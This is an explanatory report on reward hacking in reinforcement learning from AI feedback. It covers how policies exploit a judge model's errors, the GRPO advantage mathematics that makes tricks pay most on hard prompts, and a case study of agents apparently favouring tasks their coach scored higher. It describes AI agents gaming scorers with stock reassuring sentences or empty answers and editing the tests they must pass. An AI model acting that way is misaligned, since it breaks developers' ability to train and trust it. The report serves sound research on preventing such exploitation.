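# How AI agents game the AI model that scores their training, and whether a stronger scorer prevents it

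## Training an AI agent on scores from another AI model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it to turn a language model, which predicts text, into an assistant that follows instructions or an agent that works through tasks by running code and editing files.

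A short program can score a sum or a game of chess. No such program exists for much of what people want from agents, so developers increasingly have a second AI model grade the agent's work. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think it could become the dominant method for tasks without known answers (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026).

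The model being trained is called the *policy*, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer or action. The model that grades it is called the *judge*. Training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the judge scores highly, so if the judge makes mistakes, the policy may learn to score better without doing the task better. Whether a stronger judge prevents this or only changes which mistakes the policy exploits is an open question.

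### One training step

*Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) describes an experiment on how policies exploit judges of mathematics answers. At each step, the policy receives 32 problems and writes 8 answers to each, 256 in all. The 8 answers differ because the policy picks its words partly at random, according to the probabilities it assigns them. The judge then grades each answer, for example 1 for accept and 0 for reject, and the reward depends only on this grade.

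Next the algorithm turns scores into *advantages*. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than a baseline. In GRPO, the widely used algorithm in this experiment, the baseline is the average score of the answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts two of the eight answers, those two have positive advantages and the other six have negative ones. The algorithm then slightly changes the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the two accepted answers more probable and the six rejected ones less probable. If all eight get the same verdict, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from them, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scorers, points out. The updated policy then gets the next 32 problems. After 300 steps the judge has graded 76,800 answers.

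If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it has the same advantage as the correct one. The algorithm has no other information, so it makes the wrong answer more probable by the same rule. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including mistakes.

Some developers smooth the scores by averaging repeated verdicts from the judge. Kenton and colleagues ask their judge for eight verdicts on each solution, so a solution that wins six of them earns 0.75. Averaging reduces the effect of inconsistent verdicts but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

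### Why a model does the grading

When a task has a right answer, developers don't need a judge, because a program can compare the policy's final answer with an answer key or run the policy's code against a set of tests. This is cheap and needs no human labour, but it covers a limited range of work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, point out that tests don't fully cover even coding, since good code should be maintainable and an agent should not pass tests by subverting what the user wanted. Writing quality and open-ended research have no answer key. People could grade such work, but a single attempt by an agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write), and nobody can read that quickly enough to provide the scores a training run needs.

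The practice of scoring one model with another grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, before it was applied to agents. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the policy, the model that produces the answers, on the reward model's output, a single number. Building the reward model typically took tens of thousands of human labels.

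In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced some of those labels with an AI model's judgments. They wrote about ten principles in plain language, showed a model a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour and two possible responses, and asked which response better fitted one of the principles. They trained a preference model on many such choices, along with human labels for helpfulness, and then trained the policy against that preference model, so the AI's judgments reached the policy only indirectly. They also tried letting the model reason in writing before it chose, which made the larger models markedly more accurate on 438 test comparisons.

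More recent judges grade the policy's work directly and reason before they do. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes dropping single-number reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy also judges attempts, using a *rubric* (a written list of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports robust scores from only a small set of human annotations. When xAI announced its Grok 4.1 model in November 2025, it said it had used "frontier agentic reasoning models as reward models" to train for style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, none of which a program can check.

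### Judges and coaches

A judge in the narrow sense grades a finished piece of work. If an agent took fifty actions to produce it, the judge's single score applies to all fifty, including the mistakes. A *coach* scores each action along the way. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses the word to mark this difference in its work on teams of agents. Its coach receives an agent's role, the material the agent had, the action it took and whatever the software returned, and scores the action from 0 to 10. When one agent fails to save a file and the next one crashes because the file is missing, the coach can mark down the first agent.

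A coach model can make all the mistakes a judge model can, and it has many more chances to make them because it scores every action the agent takes.

### How a judge can be wrong

A *false positive*, a wrong or poor answer that the scorer accepts, rewards the policy for doing the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme case in which AI judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. A *false negative*, a good answer that the scorer rejects, withholds a reward the policy had earned. This happens when a checker with "1/2" in its answer key rejects "0.5".

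*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in several models that might serve as judges. On answers to medical questions, graded one rubric criterion at a time, OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. For the larger GPT-5, the figures were 4.4% and 3.0%. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of verdicts and wrongly withheld it in only 1.0%, so nearly all its mistakes favoured the policy. These percentages are shares of all verdicts. Gupta and Joshi define the false-positive rate as the share of *wrong* answers that the judge accepts, which gives a higher figure for the same judge, so rates from different studies are comparable only if they use the same definition.

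To tell whether a judge's verdict is wrong, developers need something to compare it with. A *gold measure* is a check that they keep out of training and use only to see whether the policy has really improved. Kenton and colleagues trained on competition-style mathematics because they knew the final answers, which they could hide from the training process and use to track how the judge's scores were changing the policy. On open-ended tasks, the gold measure is usually less certain. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three leading models from different companies, which they describe as a stronger reference, "not ground truth". Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a result that the combined verdicts of nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes.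 If the gold measure has the same blind spot as the judge, it will miss the same failures.

A *frozen judge* keeps the same weights and instructions throughout training. Kenton and colleagues, for example, used Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge to grade the policy. DeepSeek's judge is not frozen, because training changes it too. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, warns against applying conclusions about one kind of judge to the other, because a defence that works while the policy adapts to a fixed scorer may fail once developers also revise the scorer in response.

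A *stateless judge* scores each item alone, with no record of its earlier scores or of the training they drive. If three quarters of the policy's answers came to open with the same flattering sentence, anyone who looked through a day's output would notice, but a stateless judge could not, because it receives only one answer at a time. Li and colleagues call this limitation, which they encountered in their own coach, "stateless evaluation." Statelessness is separate from freezing, since a developer could give a frozen judge a log of its past scores, or retrain a judge every night and still have it grade each answer in isolation.

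### Reward hacking and judge exploitation

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as a shift during training towards outputs that maximise the score while the quality that the score was supposed to track gets worse. It presents this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. The term covers behaviour ranging from padded answers and flattery to invented reasoning and rewritten tests.

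*Judge exploitation*, a narrower idea, is training that raises the judge's score without the improvement the score is meant to measure. Wahi's working sign of trouble is a rising score while independently checked quality falls, but quality need not fall. In one case Wahi reports, a revision to a system's instructions raised the pass rate a judge gave its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. The revision did not alter the system's weights, but changes to weights can exploit a judge in the same way.

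A policy can exploit a flaw in the judge without understanding it. In Wahi's account, a process that keeps favouring high-scoring outputs will concentrate on the flaw by itself, much as animals can be bred for a trait without understanding it. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, under heavy training, a policy comes to recognise the judge as something it can manipulate. That may be true of some models, but the definition of judge exploitation does not require such recognition.

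A policy exploits a judge's errors when training moves it towards wrong answers that the judge accepts. The judge's original error rate does not count as exploitation. *Which Loopholes Get Found* tests for this movement every ten steps. The policy answers 100 held-out problems twice, and the experimenters count the answers that show a particular type of flaw, are wrong by the gold measure and still get the judge's approval. They record exploitation only when the share of such answers is at least five percentage points above its starting level at two checks in a row.

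Tampering is a different problem from exploiting a judge, although the two often go by the same name. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds a flaw in its setup and modifies the tests it is supposed to pass. The agent gets a reward it has not earned, but not because a judge overrated its work. Wang and colleagues classify exploiting a judge separately from altering tests, logs or tools. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Locking the test files stops an agent from editing them but does not stop a judge from overrating confident prose. The two problems overlap when the judge is also supposed to spot tampering, because an agent can edit the tests and then write a summary that gets past the judge.

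### What a stronger judge might change

If agents exploit a judge's errors, a judge that makes fewer errors should leave less to exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues found roughly this in medicine and science, where a stronger judge substantially reduced exploitation but did not end it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton doubt that a stronger judge alone can end it. They hypothesise that an agent trained hard against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit flaws in it unless developers add something to the process. Li and colleagues see more promise in a strong coach that also has access to the training history. They expect that such a coach could detect and correct its own biases.

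The disagreement is about which failures remain when a stronger judge scores the training. The judge may catch more failures of every kind, leaving fewer of the same mistakes. Or it may catch the crude failures while the policy still earns reward from ones that are harder to detect, both for the judge and for whoever checks the judge. A drop in detected failures is consistent with both accounts, so telling them apart depends heavily on the quality of the gold measure.

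Which judge is stronger may also change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues ranked their candidate judges on the policy's answers before training, which is the natural time to choose a judge, but training changes those answers. Gupta and Joshi caution that almost every error rate in the literature comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a judge in use scores a policy that keeps changing. A judge's accuracy before training may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the answers that its own scores have encouraged.

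## The coach that scored regression tasks higher

Li and colleagues wanted to train several agents as a team, not to study judge exploitation. They used a coach because a single score at the end of a long job doesn't show which agent helped and which one broke something. The team improved overall, but partway through training it stopped improving on one type of task and kept improving on another, which the coach scored higher. Li and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned to exploit this difference in scoring.

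### Three agents and a coach

The tasks came from DSBench, a collection of data-science problems in the style of the competition site Kaggle. In each task, the agents get a table of data with known outcomes and predict the hidden outcomes for a second table. They predict a category in *classification* tasks, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and a number in *regression* tasks, such as a price.

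Three agents, each with its own weights, work in sequence. The Data Engineer cleans the data and saves it to files. The Modeler uses those files to build a predictive model and saves it. The Analyst loads the model, applies it to the second table and writes out the predictions.

The coach receives each agent's work, any error messages and a record of which files exist. Its instructions reserve scores of 8 or 9 out of 10 for code that ran, saved all the required files and used a sound method, and scores of 0 or 1 for actions that produced nothing useful. The published configuration lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the coach for these tasks.

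The coach could catch subtle mistakes. For example, while preparing medical records for a stroke-prediction task, the Data Engineer listed the columns to process before it had created two new ones, so the program would have silently dropped them. The coach spotted the problem and gave the action 6 out of 10.

When the coach scored the Analyst, it received measurements of how well the predictions matched the true outcomes, and its instructions capped the score based on them. The Data Engineer and the Modeler had no such cap, so their scores depended much more on the coach's judgment of their work.

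Li and colleagues chose an algorithm called REINFORCE++ over GRPO to turn scores into advantages. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which makes sense only when every attempt starts from the same place. Here, the Modeler may start two attempts at one task from different files, because the Data Engineer's work varies. REINFORCE++ compares each action with all the actions in the training batch, whatever their task. This is called *batch normalisation of advantages*, and it puts regression and classification actions on a single scale.

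### Results after 11 and 21 epochs

The agents trained on 64 tasks, attempting each twice per *epoch* (a pass through the set). Li and colleagues tested them on six other tasks. A run counted as a success if the team produced predictions that could be scored, even poor ones. The table gives the results before training, at epoch 11, when overall success was highest, and at epoch 21. The last three rows show how many points higher, on average, the coach scored each agent on regression than on classification.

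| | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification runs that succeeded | 43.8% (7 of 16) | 56.2% (9 of 16) | 43.8% (7 of 16) |
| Regression runs that succeeded | 62.5% (5 of 8) | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 87.5% (7 of 8) |
| Data Engineer: regression gap | +1.15 | +1.40 | +1.67 |
| Modeler: regression gap | +0.51 | +1.06 | +1.02 |
| Analyst: regression gap | +1.80 | +1.17 | +0.77 |

Both types of task improved up to epoch 11, and the overall success rate rose from 50.0% to 66.7%. After that, classification tasks fell back to where they had started. The success rate on regression tasks held steady, and predictions became more accurate, with the typical error in successful runs shrinking from 9.5% to 8.0% of the range of possible values.

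The method also worked on competition mathematics, where a different team of three agents solved problems, ran code to check the solutions and gave a final answer. In the main experiments, accuracy on unseen problems rose by 5.0 to 17.5 percentage points on AIME and by 7.8 to 17.2 on AMC, two American school competitions. When each agent could see only the previous agent's output, the gains were 5.8 points on AIME and 3.9 on AMC. Answers were scored against an answer key, so the coach's preferences could not have inflated these results. They are still somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues report the best checkpoint (saved version of the agents) for each test, and the tests had only 30 and 32 problems.

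### The explanation: agents exploiting a preference

In a blog post about the study, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) describe the coach's higher scores for regression as "a preference we didn't program, but the agents discovered and exploited." They write in a forum post, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, that the agents "optimized for the coach, not the task."

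The agents could not choose which tasks they received, so they could only have favoured regression by getting better at it at the expense of classification. Whether a bonus for every action on one type of task can have that effect depends on how the training algorithm uses the scores.

Li and colleagues also argued that the coach never corrected itself because it was stateless. A 6 for a piece of classification work and a 7 for a piece of regression work can both look reasonable, and the gap shows up only in averages over many scores, which the coach never received. A coach with a record of its past scores, which *Agent-as-a-Coach* later tried on the same kind of pipeline, could detect the gap, but it would still have to determine whether the regression work deserved the higher scores.

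### A difference of two runs

After epoch 11, classification fell from 9 successes in 16 runs to 7 in 16. If the agents' true chance of success was 50% at both points, two sets of 16 runs would differ by at least two successes about 60% of the time by luck alone.

Error bars lead to the same conclusion. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formula for error bars makes small evaluations look more precise than they are. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small counts. That interval runs from 33% to 77% for 9 successes in 16, and from 23% to 67% for 7 in 16. These results are compatible with a large decline, no change or an improvement.

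The gains are also uncertain. Overall success at epoch 11 was 16 runs in 24, up from 12, but the Wilson intervals for those two results overlap widely too.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every run were independent. According to the blog post, the 24 runs were six tasks attempted four times each, so the 16 classification runs covered only four tasks. If the agents started mishandling just one dataset, two successes could become failures.

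*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much this kind of repetition can matter. The score on 100 mathematics problems typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when the problems were variants of just 10 templates. The effect was much weaker for coding tasks that shared a repository, so Qiu's figures can't be used to estimate its size on DSBench. But they show that 16 runs on four tasks can provide much less information than 16 runs on 16 tasks.

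Li and colleagues chose epoch 11 because overall success peaked there. Chance partly determines which checkpoint scores highest, so later checkpoints will tend to look worse even if the agents haven't changed. This could account for some or all of the drop.

The study's "fair" accuracy score for classification also fell, from 0.719 at epoch 11 to 0.670 at epoch 21, but the same two runs account for the whole fall. In this score, Li and colleagues count each failed run as 50% accurate, as if the team had guessed at random. Accuracy in the successful runs was 0.889 at both epochs.

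Two other findings give the pattern a little more support. Li and colleagues tracked results throughout training and found that classification performance peaked between steps 44 and 48 of 84 and then declined, so the pattern doesn't rest on the last checkpoint alone. In successful classification runs, the F1 score, which is low when a model misses many of the cases it should find or raises many false alarms, fell from 0.309 to 0.263, slightly below its starting value of 0.288. But all these measurements come from the same four tasks and a single training run, and a second run with different random choices might have shown the opposite.

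The coach's own scores hardly changed in this period. Averaged over the three agents, they rose from 5.87 at epoch 11 to 5.96 at epoch 21. Judge exploitation by definition raises the judge's score, so a rise of 0.09 on a ten-point scale is very weak evidence of it.

### Did regression deserve the higher scores?

The blog post says the coach rated regression actions 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than "equivalent" classification actions. But the published gaps are simple differences between average scores. They don't adjust for the quality of the work, and there are reasons to think the regression work was better.

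Before any training, the agents succeeded in 5 of 8 regression runs and 7 of 16 classification runs. The coach is instructed to give high scores to code that runs and saves the right files, so a fair coach would have scored regression higher if classification stayed harder for the agents throughout training.

Some classification runs that succeeded may also have deserved low scores. In one example from the blog post, a classifier had 89% accuracy but an F1 score of only 23%. The coach gave it 4 out of 10, on the grounds that the data contained far more of one category than the other and the model wasn't learning the real signal. A model can get high accuracy on such data by nearly always predicting the common category. The average results on the test tasks look similar, with accuracy of 0.889 and an F1 score of 0.263 at epoch 21.

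The instructions may have contributed to the gap, because they capped the Analyst's score using a different measure for each type of task. For classification they used ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and the instructions capped the Analyst's score at 3 out of 10 if the model's ROC-AUC was below 0.55.

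For regression, the cap depended on the typical error as a share of the range of values. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 29% if the values were spread evenly, which allowed a score of up to 6. If the values followed a bell curve with a range of six standard deviations, the error would be about 17% and the cap would rise to 8. The rules therefore allowed a useless regression model a much higher score than a useless classifier. For the Analyst, the written rules could have favoured regression, perhaps unintentionally, even if the coach had no preference.

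These caps could help explain why the Analyst had the largest gap at the start, and perhaps why that gap shrank as the classifiers became more accurate. They applied only to the Analyst, so they can't explain the Data Engineer's gap.

The Data Engineer's gap widened from 1.15 to 1.67 points, and Li and colleagues note that this coincided with the team's shift towards regression. Over the same period, the Analyst's gap narrowed by about twice as much, from 1.80 to 0.77. Averaged over the three agents, the gap was 1.15 points at epoch 0, 1.21 at epoch 11 and 1.15 at epoch 21. Overall, the coach did not come to favour regression more strongly as the agents' results on the two types of task moved apart. These figures don't rule out the hypothesis, because a constant preference could still influence training.

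The widening gap in the Data Engineer's scores could also be a result of the poor classification work rather than its cause. The coach had instructions to trace a failed run back to whichever agent had failed to save a necessary file. If the Data Engineer caused many of the classification failures, the coach would have given it lower scores on those tasks.

### Would a stronger coach have helped?

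Li and colleagues expect the advantage of a stronger coach to be mainly "quantitative rather than qualitative." They think a weaker coach would still push the agents in roughly the right direction, but its scores would be noisier, so training would take longer. They reason that any coach receives error messages and other feedback that the agents don't, and that criticising an action afterwards is easier than choosing it. They did not test this prediction by comparing stronger and weaker coaches on the same tasks. They used one coach model for the data-science tasks and another, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for mathematics.

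If the coach did have an unjustified preference for regression, that was a consistent error, which doesn't average out as noise does. A stronger coach that scored more reliably but had the same preference would pass it on to the agents more clearly. It would help only if being more capable also reduced the preference, and the coach in this study was already a leading model. The forum post makes a weaker claim than the paper on this point, saying that a smarter coach might catch the problem or "might just create more sophisticated failure modes."

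A direct test would use many more test tasks and train the same agents several times with the coach's original scores, then several more times after subtracting the average score for each type of task, so that regression no longer had an advantage. If classification declined only with the original scores, the scoring gap would be the likely cause. If it declined in both cases, something else would have to be the cause, perhaps too many passes over the same 64 tasks. Li and colleagues' study had one run and no such comparison, so it shows a pattern worth testing but can't establish the cause.

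## What a policy can learn from a judge's errors, in theory

Some of a judge's errors only slow training, while others reward the policy for being wrong in a particular way. The effect depends on what the errors have in common, how the algorithm turns scores into advantages, and whether the policy ever produces the answers that the judge scores incorrectly.

### Random errors

Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers at random with probability p, its false-positive rate, and rejects correct answers at random with probability n, its false-negative rate. A correct answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong answer earns p. The algorithm only compares answers with one another, so what matters is the difference:

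J = (1 − n) − p = 1 − p − n

Statisticians call J Youden's index. If p = 0.2 and n = 0.1, the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and 90% of correct ones, so J = 0.7. Training still favours correct answers, but the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect judge.

If p rises to 0.9 while n stays at 0.1, J falls to 0. The judge then accepts 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, so its verdicts carry no information about which are correct. It could still look accurate, because it would be right 82% of the time if 90% of the policy's answers were correct. If p = 0.9 and n = 0.3, J is −0.2. The judge accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, so training makes the policy worse.

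Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for how this plays out under GRPO. If w is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, then in the simplest case

dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Every other factor on the right is positive, so the sign of J decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. As long as J is above zero, random errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. By Rad and colleagues' estimate, a judge with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as a perfect one.

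Late in training, the delay can be worse than that. Under the equation, if the judge never rejects a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as the inverse square of the number of training steps. If the judge rejects any correct answers, the share eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Halving the remaining errors then requires training for twice as long, instead of about 1.4 times as long.

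Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs while they randomly flipped some of the test results. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Gupta and Joshi point out that the type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

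Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without any flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning.

### Errors the policy can trigger

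Gupta and Joshi call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error depends on another property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, and a policy can learn to produce that property.

Take the judge with p = 0.2 and n = 0.1 again, but suppose it accepts a wrong answer if and only if the answer contains a certain reassuring sentence. Before training, a fifth of the policy's wrong answers contain the sentence and none of its correct answers do, so a test would give the same error rates, and J would still be 0.7. But the judge accepts every wrong answer with the sentence and only 90% of correct answers, so the policy gets the most reward by writing the sentence. As the sentence spreads from a fifth of the wrong answers to all of them, p rises from 0.2 to 1 and J falls from 0.7 to −0.1, even though the judge hasn't changed.

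Now suppose a stronger judge has the same weakness for a different sentence, which appears in only 2% of the wrong answers. Its false-positive rate is ten times lower, and J is 0.88. If it accepts every answer with that sentence, the incentive is the same and the policy can reach the same result. The incentive goes away only if the judge stops accepting wrong answers because they contain the sentence. The lower error rate delays that result, because there are fewer such answers to reinforce at first, and the delay may outlast the training run.

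Not every systematic error is exploitable. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Zhang with coding tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The faulty tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2 points, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The policy apparently had no general trick to learn from the faulty tests. Systematic false negatives can also be harmless once the policy adapts. For example, some policies learned to put their final answer in a box because the checker rejected correct answers that were unboxed.

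Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. They note that no one has yet extended Rad and colleagues' analysis to errors that a policy can learn to trigger. The arithmetic above therefore shows the direction of the incentive, but not how quickly a policy would follow it.

### Why exploits earn most on hard prompts

GRPO makes some prompts much better places to exploit a judge than others. As well as subtracting the average score of a group of answers, the usual version divides by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the group has 8 answers and the judge accepts a share q of them, giving each accepted answer 1 and each rejected answer 0. The average score is q, so an accepted answer is 1 − q above average. The variance of the eight scores, calculated in the usual way for a sample, is 8q(1 − q)/7. The advantage of an accepted answer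 is therefore

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

| Accepted answers in a group of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

On a hard prompt, most honest attempts fail. If one answer gets past the judge with a trick, it may be the only accepted answer in its group of eight, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. On an easy prompt where the judge accepts six of the eight answers, an answer that uses the same trick has an advantage of 0.54. *Which Loopholes Get Found* reports advantages of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard prompts and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones early in training with exploitable judges.

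Training is also less likely to reinforce a trick that works only some of the time on easy prompts than on hard ones. On average, it reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts that pattern more often than the policy's other answers to the same prompt. If the judge accepts a trick 40% of the time, the trick tends to become more common on prompts where the judge accepts 15% of honest attempts and less common where it accepts 75%.

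A correct answer to a hard prompt has the same large advantage, so hard prompts are not bad in themselves. But tricks are easier to reuse than solutions, which rarely carry over from one hard problem to another. A stock sentence that fools the judge on one problem may also fool it on the next. Once all eight answers use a trick that always works, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't push the policy back towards honest attempts.

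### A preference for one type of task

The coach in Li and colleagues' study scored regression tasks higher than classification tasks, and the researchers suspected that their agents had learned to exploit this. Whether agents could do so is partly a mathematical question. The analysis below uses the researchers' published algorithm, but the argument is original to this report and they did not test it.

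Suppose the coach adds the same bonus, b, to every action on a regression task, good or bad. When the policy takes an action a, which it does with probability π(a), the bonus pushes the weights in the direction that makes a more likely, which is written ∇log π(a). Averaged over all the actions the policy might take, the push is

Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all rise together. For example, suppose the policy chooses A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and each gets a bonus of 0.6. In the standard representation of such a choice, picking A raises A's internal score (its *logit*) in proportion to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and picking B lowers it in proportion to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A's average gain, 0.7 × 0.18 = 0.126, therefore equals its average loss, 0.3 × 0.42 = 0.126.

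GRPO would remove the bonus even before averaging. If the scores of all the answers to one prompt rise by 1.2 points, their average rises by the same amount, so the advantages stay the same. Li and colleagues' batch normalisation leaves the bonus in.

Suppose a batch has equal numbers of regression and classification actions, which average 6.2 and 5.0 points because the coach scores regression 1.2 points too high relative to classification. The batch average is 5.6. A regression action that scores 6.0 is slightly worse than usual for regression, but training makes it more likely because it is 0.4 points above the batch average. A classification action that scores 5.5 is better than usual for classification, but training makes it less likely because it is below the batch average. The errors from updates like these cancel out over many samples, even though the individual updates look badly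 wrong.

A constant preference for regression adds noise and slightly weakens the signal, but on its own it doesn't train agents to get better at regression or worse at classification. If scores within each type of task have a standard deviation of 2 points, the preference raises the standard deviation of the whole batch from 2.00 to 2.09, which shrinks the useful part of each advantage by about 4%. The preference could still matter if the conditions behind this argument don't hold, and some of them may not have held in Li and colleagues' training.

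Noise averages out only with enough samples, and Li and colleagues' agents attempted each task only 42 times, so it may not have averaged out. Rad and colleagues compare this kind of noise to genetic drift, in which a trait spreads or disappears by luck. Drift has no preferred direction, so it could have hurt regression just as easily. But it can be stronger for one type of task. If three quarters of the actions in the example came from regression tasks, the batch average would be 5.9, and the preference would shift regression scores by +0.3 and classification scores by −0.9, so classification, the rarer type, would get the noisier updates.

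Clipping could turn some of this noise into a consistent push. Li and colleagues' algorithm stops an action from contributing to an update once its probability has moved more than 20% in the direction its advantage favours. Suppose a policy takes one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. On a regression task, where the preference shifts advantages upwards, a sample of the rare action can raise its probability to 12% before clipping stops it. The common action never reaches its limit, because 20% above 90% is more than 100%. The upward pushes on the two actions therefore no longer balance, and the policy drifts towards the common action. On a classification task, the preference shifts advantages downwards. Clipping again restricts the rare action first, so the policy drifts away from the common action. If the common actions were good ones, this would help regression and harm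 classification.

That effect requires several updates from the same batch, since clipping depends on how far the policy has moved from the version that produced the batch. It may also be tiny, since Rad and colleagues calculate that, to a first approximation, clipping does not change the average direction of learning when steps are small. Researchers disagree about how much it matters in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points. One group attributed the gain to clipping, which they said reinforced a useful habit the model already had. Another thought the model had seen the test problems before, and a third calculated that the clipping effect was too small to explain the gain.

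A difference in the spread of scores would affect training systematically, not just add noise. Suppose the coach's scores vary by 2 points around the average for regression but only 1 point for classification. With batch normalisation, doing unusually well at regression then moves the weights twice as far as doing equally well at classification. If the two types of task need different changes to the same weights, training will tend to favour regression. GRPO would prevent this by dividing each group's scores by their own standard deviation. We can't tell from the gaps Li and colleagues published whether the spreads differed.

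The argument also assumes that nothing the policy does affects the bonus. The type of task is fixed, but an agent's early actions can change how many later actions it takes, and the coach scores each one.

### Scores for every action

In Li and colleagues' algorithm, an action's advantage starts out as the undiscounted sum of its own score and the scores of all later actions by the same agent on that task. The scores run from 0 to 1 (the coach's ten-point scale divided by ten), so another action can add to the sum but can't reduce it, apart from a small penalty for moving away from the original model. The Data Engineer could take up to three turns, the Modeler five and the Analyst two.

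If one Modeler does the job well in a single turn and scores 0.8, while another takes five mediocre turns at 0.5 each, the first action has a total of 0.8 in the quick run and 2.5 in the slow one. Batch normalisation subtracts the same average from both, so training favours the start of the slow run. A judge's preference for regression would widen the gap. At 0.12 per action, it would add 0.12 to the quick run and 0.60 to the slow one, so it would no longer be a fixed bonus for the prompt. Subtracting a typical score from each action *before* summing would remove most of the incentive, because a mediocre turn would add almost nothing to the total.

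Li and colleagues' agents showed no clear sign of padding their work in this way. In the mathematics experiments, the larger model's Code Executor, the agent that ran programs to check solutions, called its tools more often as training went on. A tool call can lead to another scored turn, so summing the scores would encourage more calls. But Li and colleagues interpreted the increase as the agent learning to use its tools, which fits the improvement in accuracy equally well.

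Summed scores did cause trouble in *Stop Summation*, by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025). They trained a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a mathematical solution, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they summed the scores, training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. The scorer gave high marks to the opening steps of a solution, in which the policy thought about the problem, and summing amplified this effect, so the policy learned to write those steps without solving the problem.

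Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so a solution scored only as high as its worst step. If three steps score 8, 8 and 3, adding three more steps that score 6 each raises the sum from 19 to 37 but leaves the minimum at 3. With this change, the policy reached 49.3% at its best checkpoint, slightly above the 48.3% from training on known answers.

Using the minimum delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Around step 270, the policy began to give empty answers or phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", which the scorer rated highly. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer rated each step without information about whether more steps would follow. The minimum may also have contributed, because an extra step can lower it but cannot raise it. This made very short solutions the safest, whereas the previous formula had encouraged the policy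 to write too many steps.

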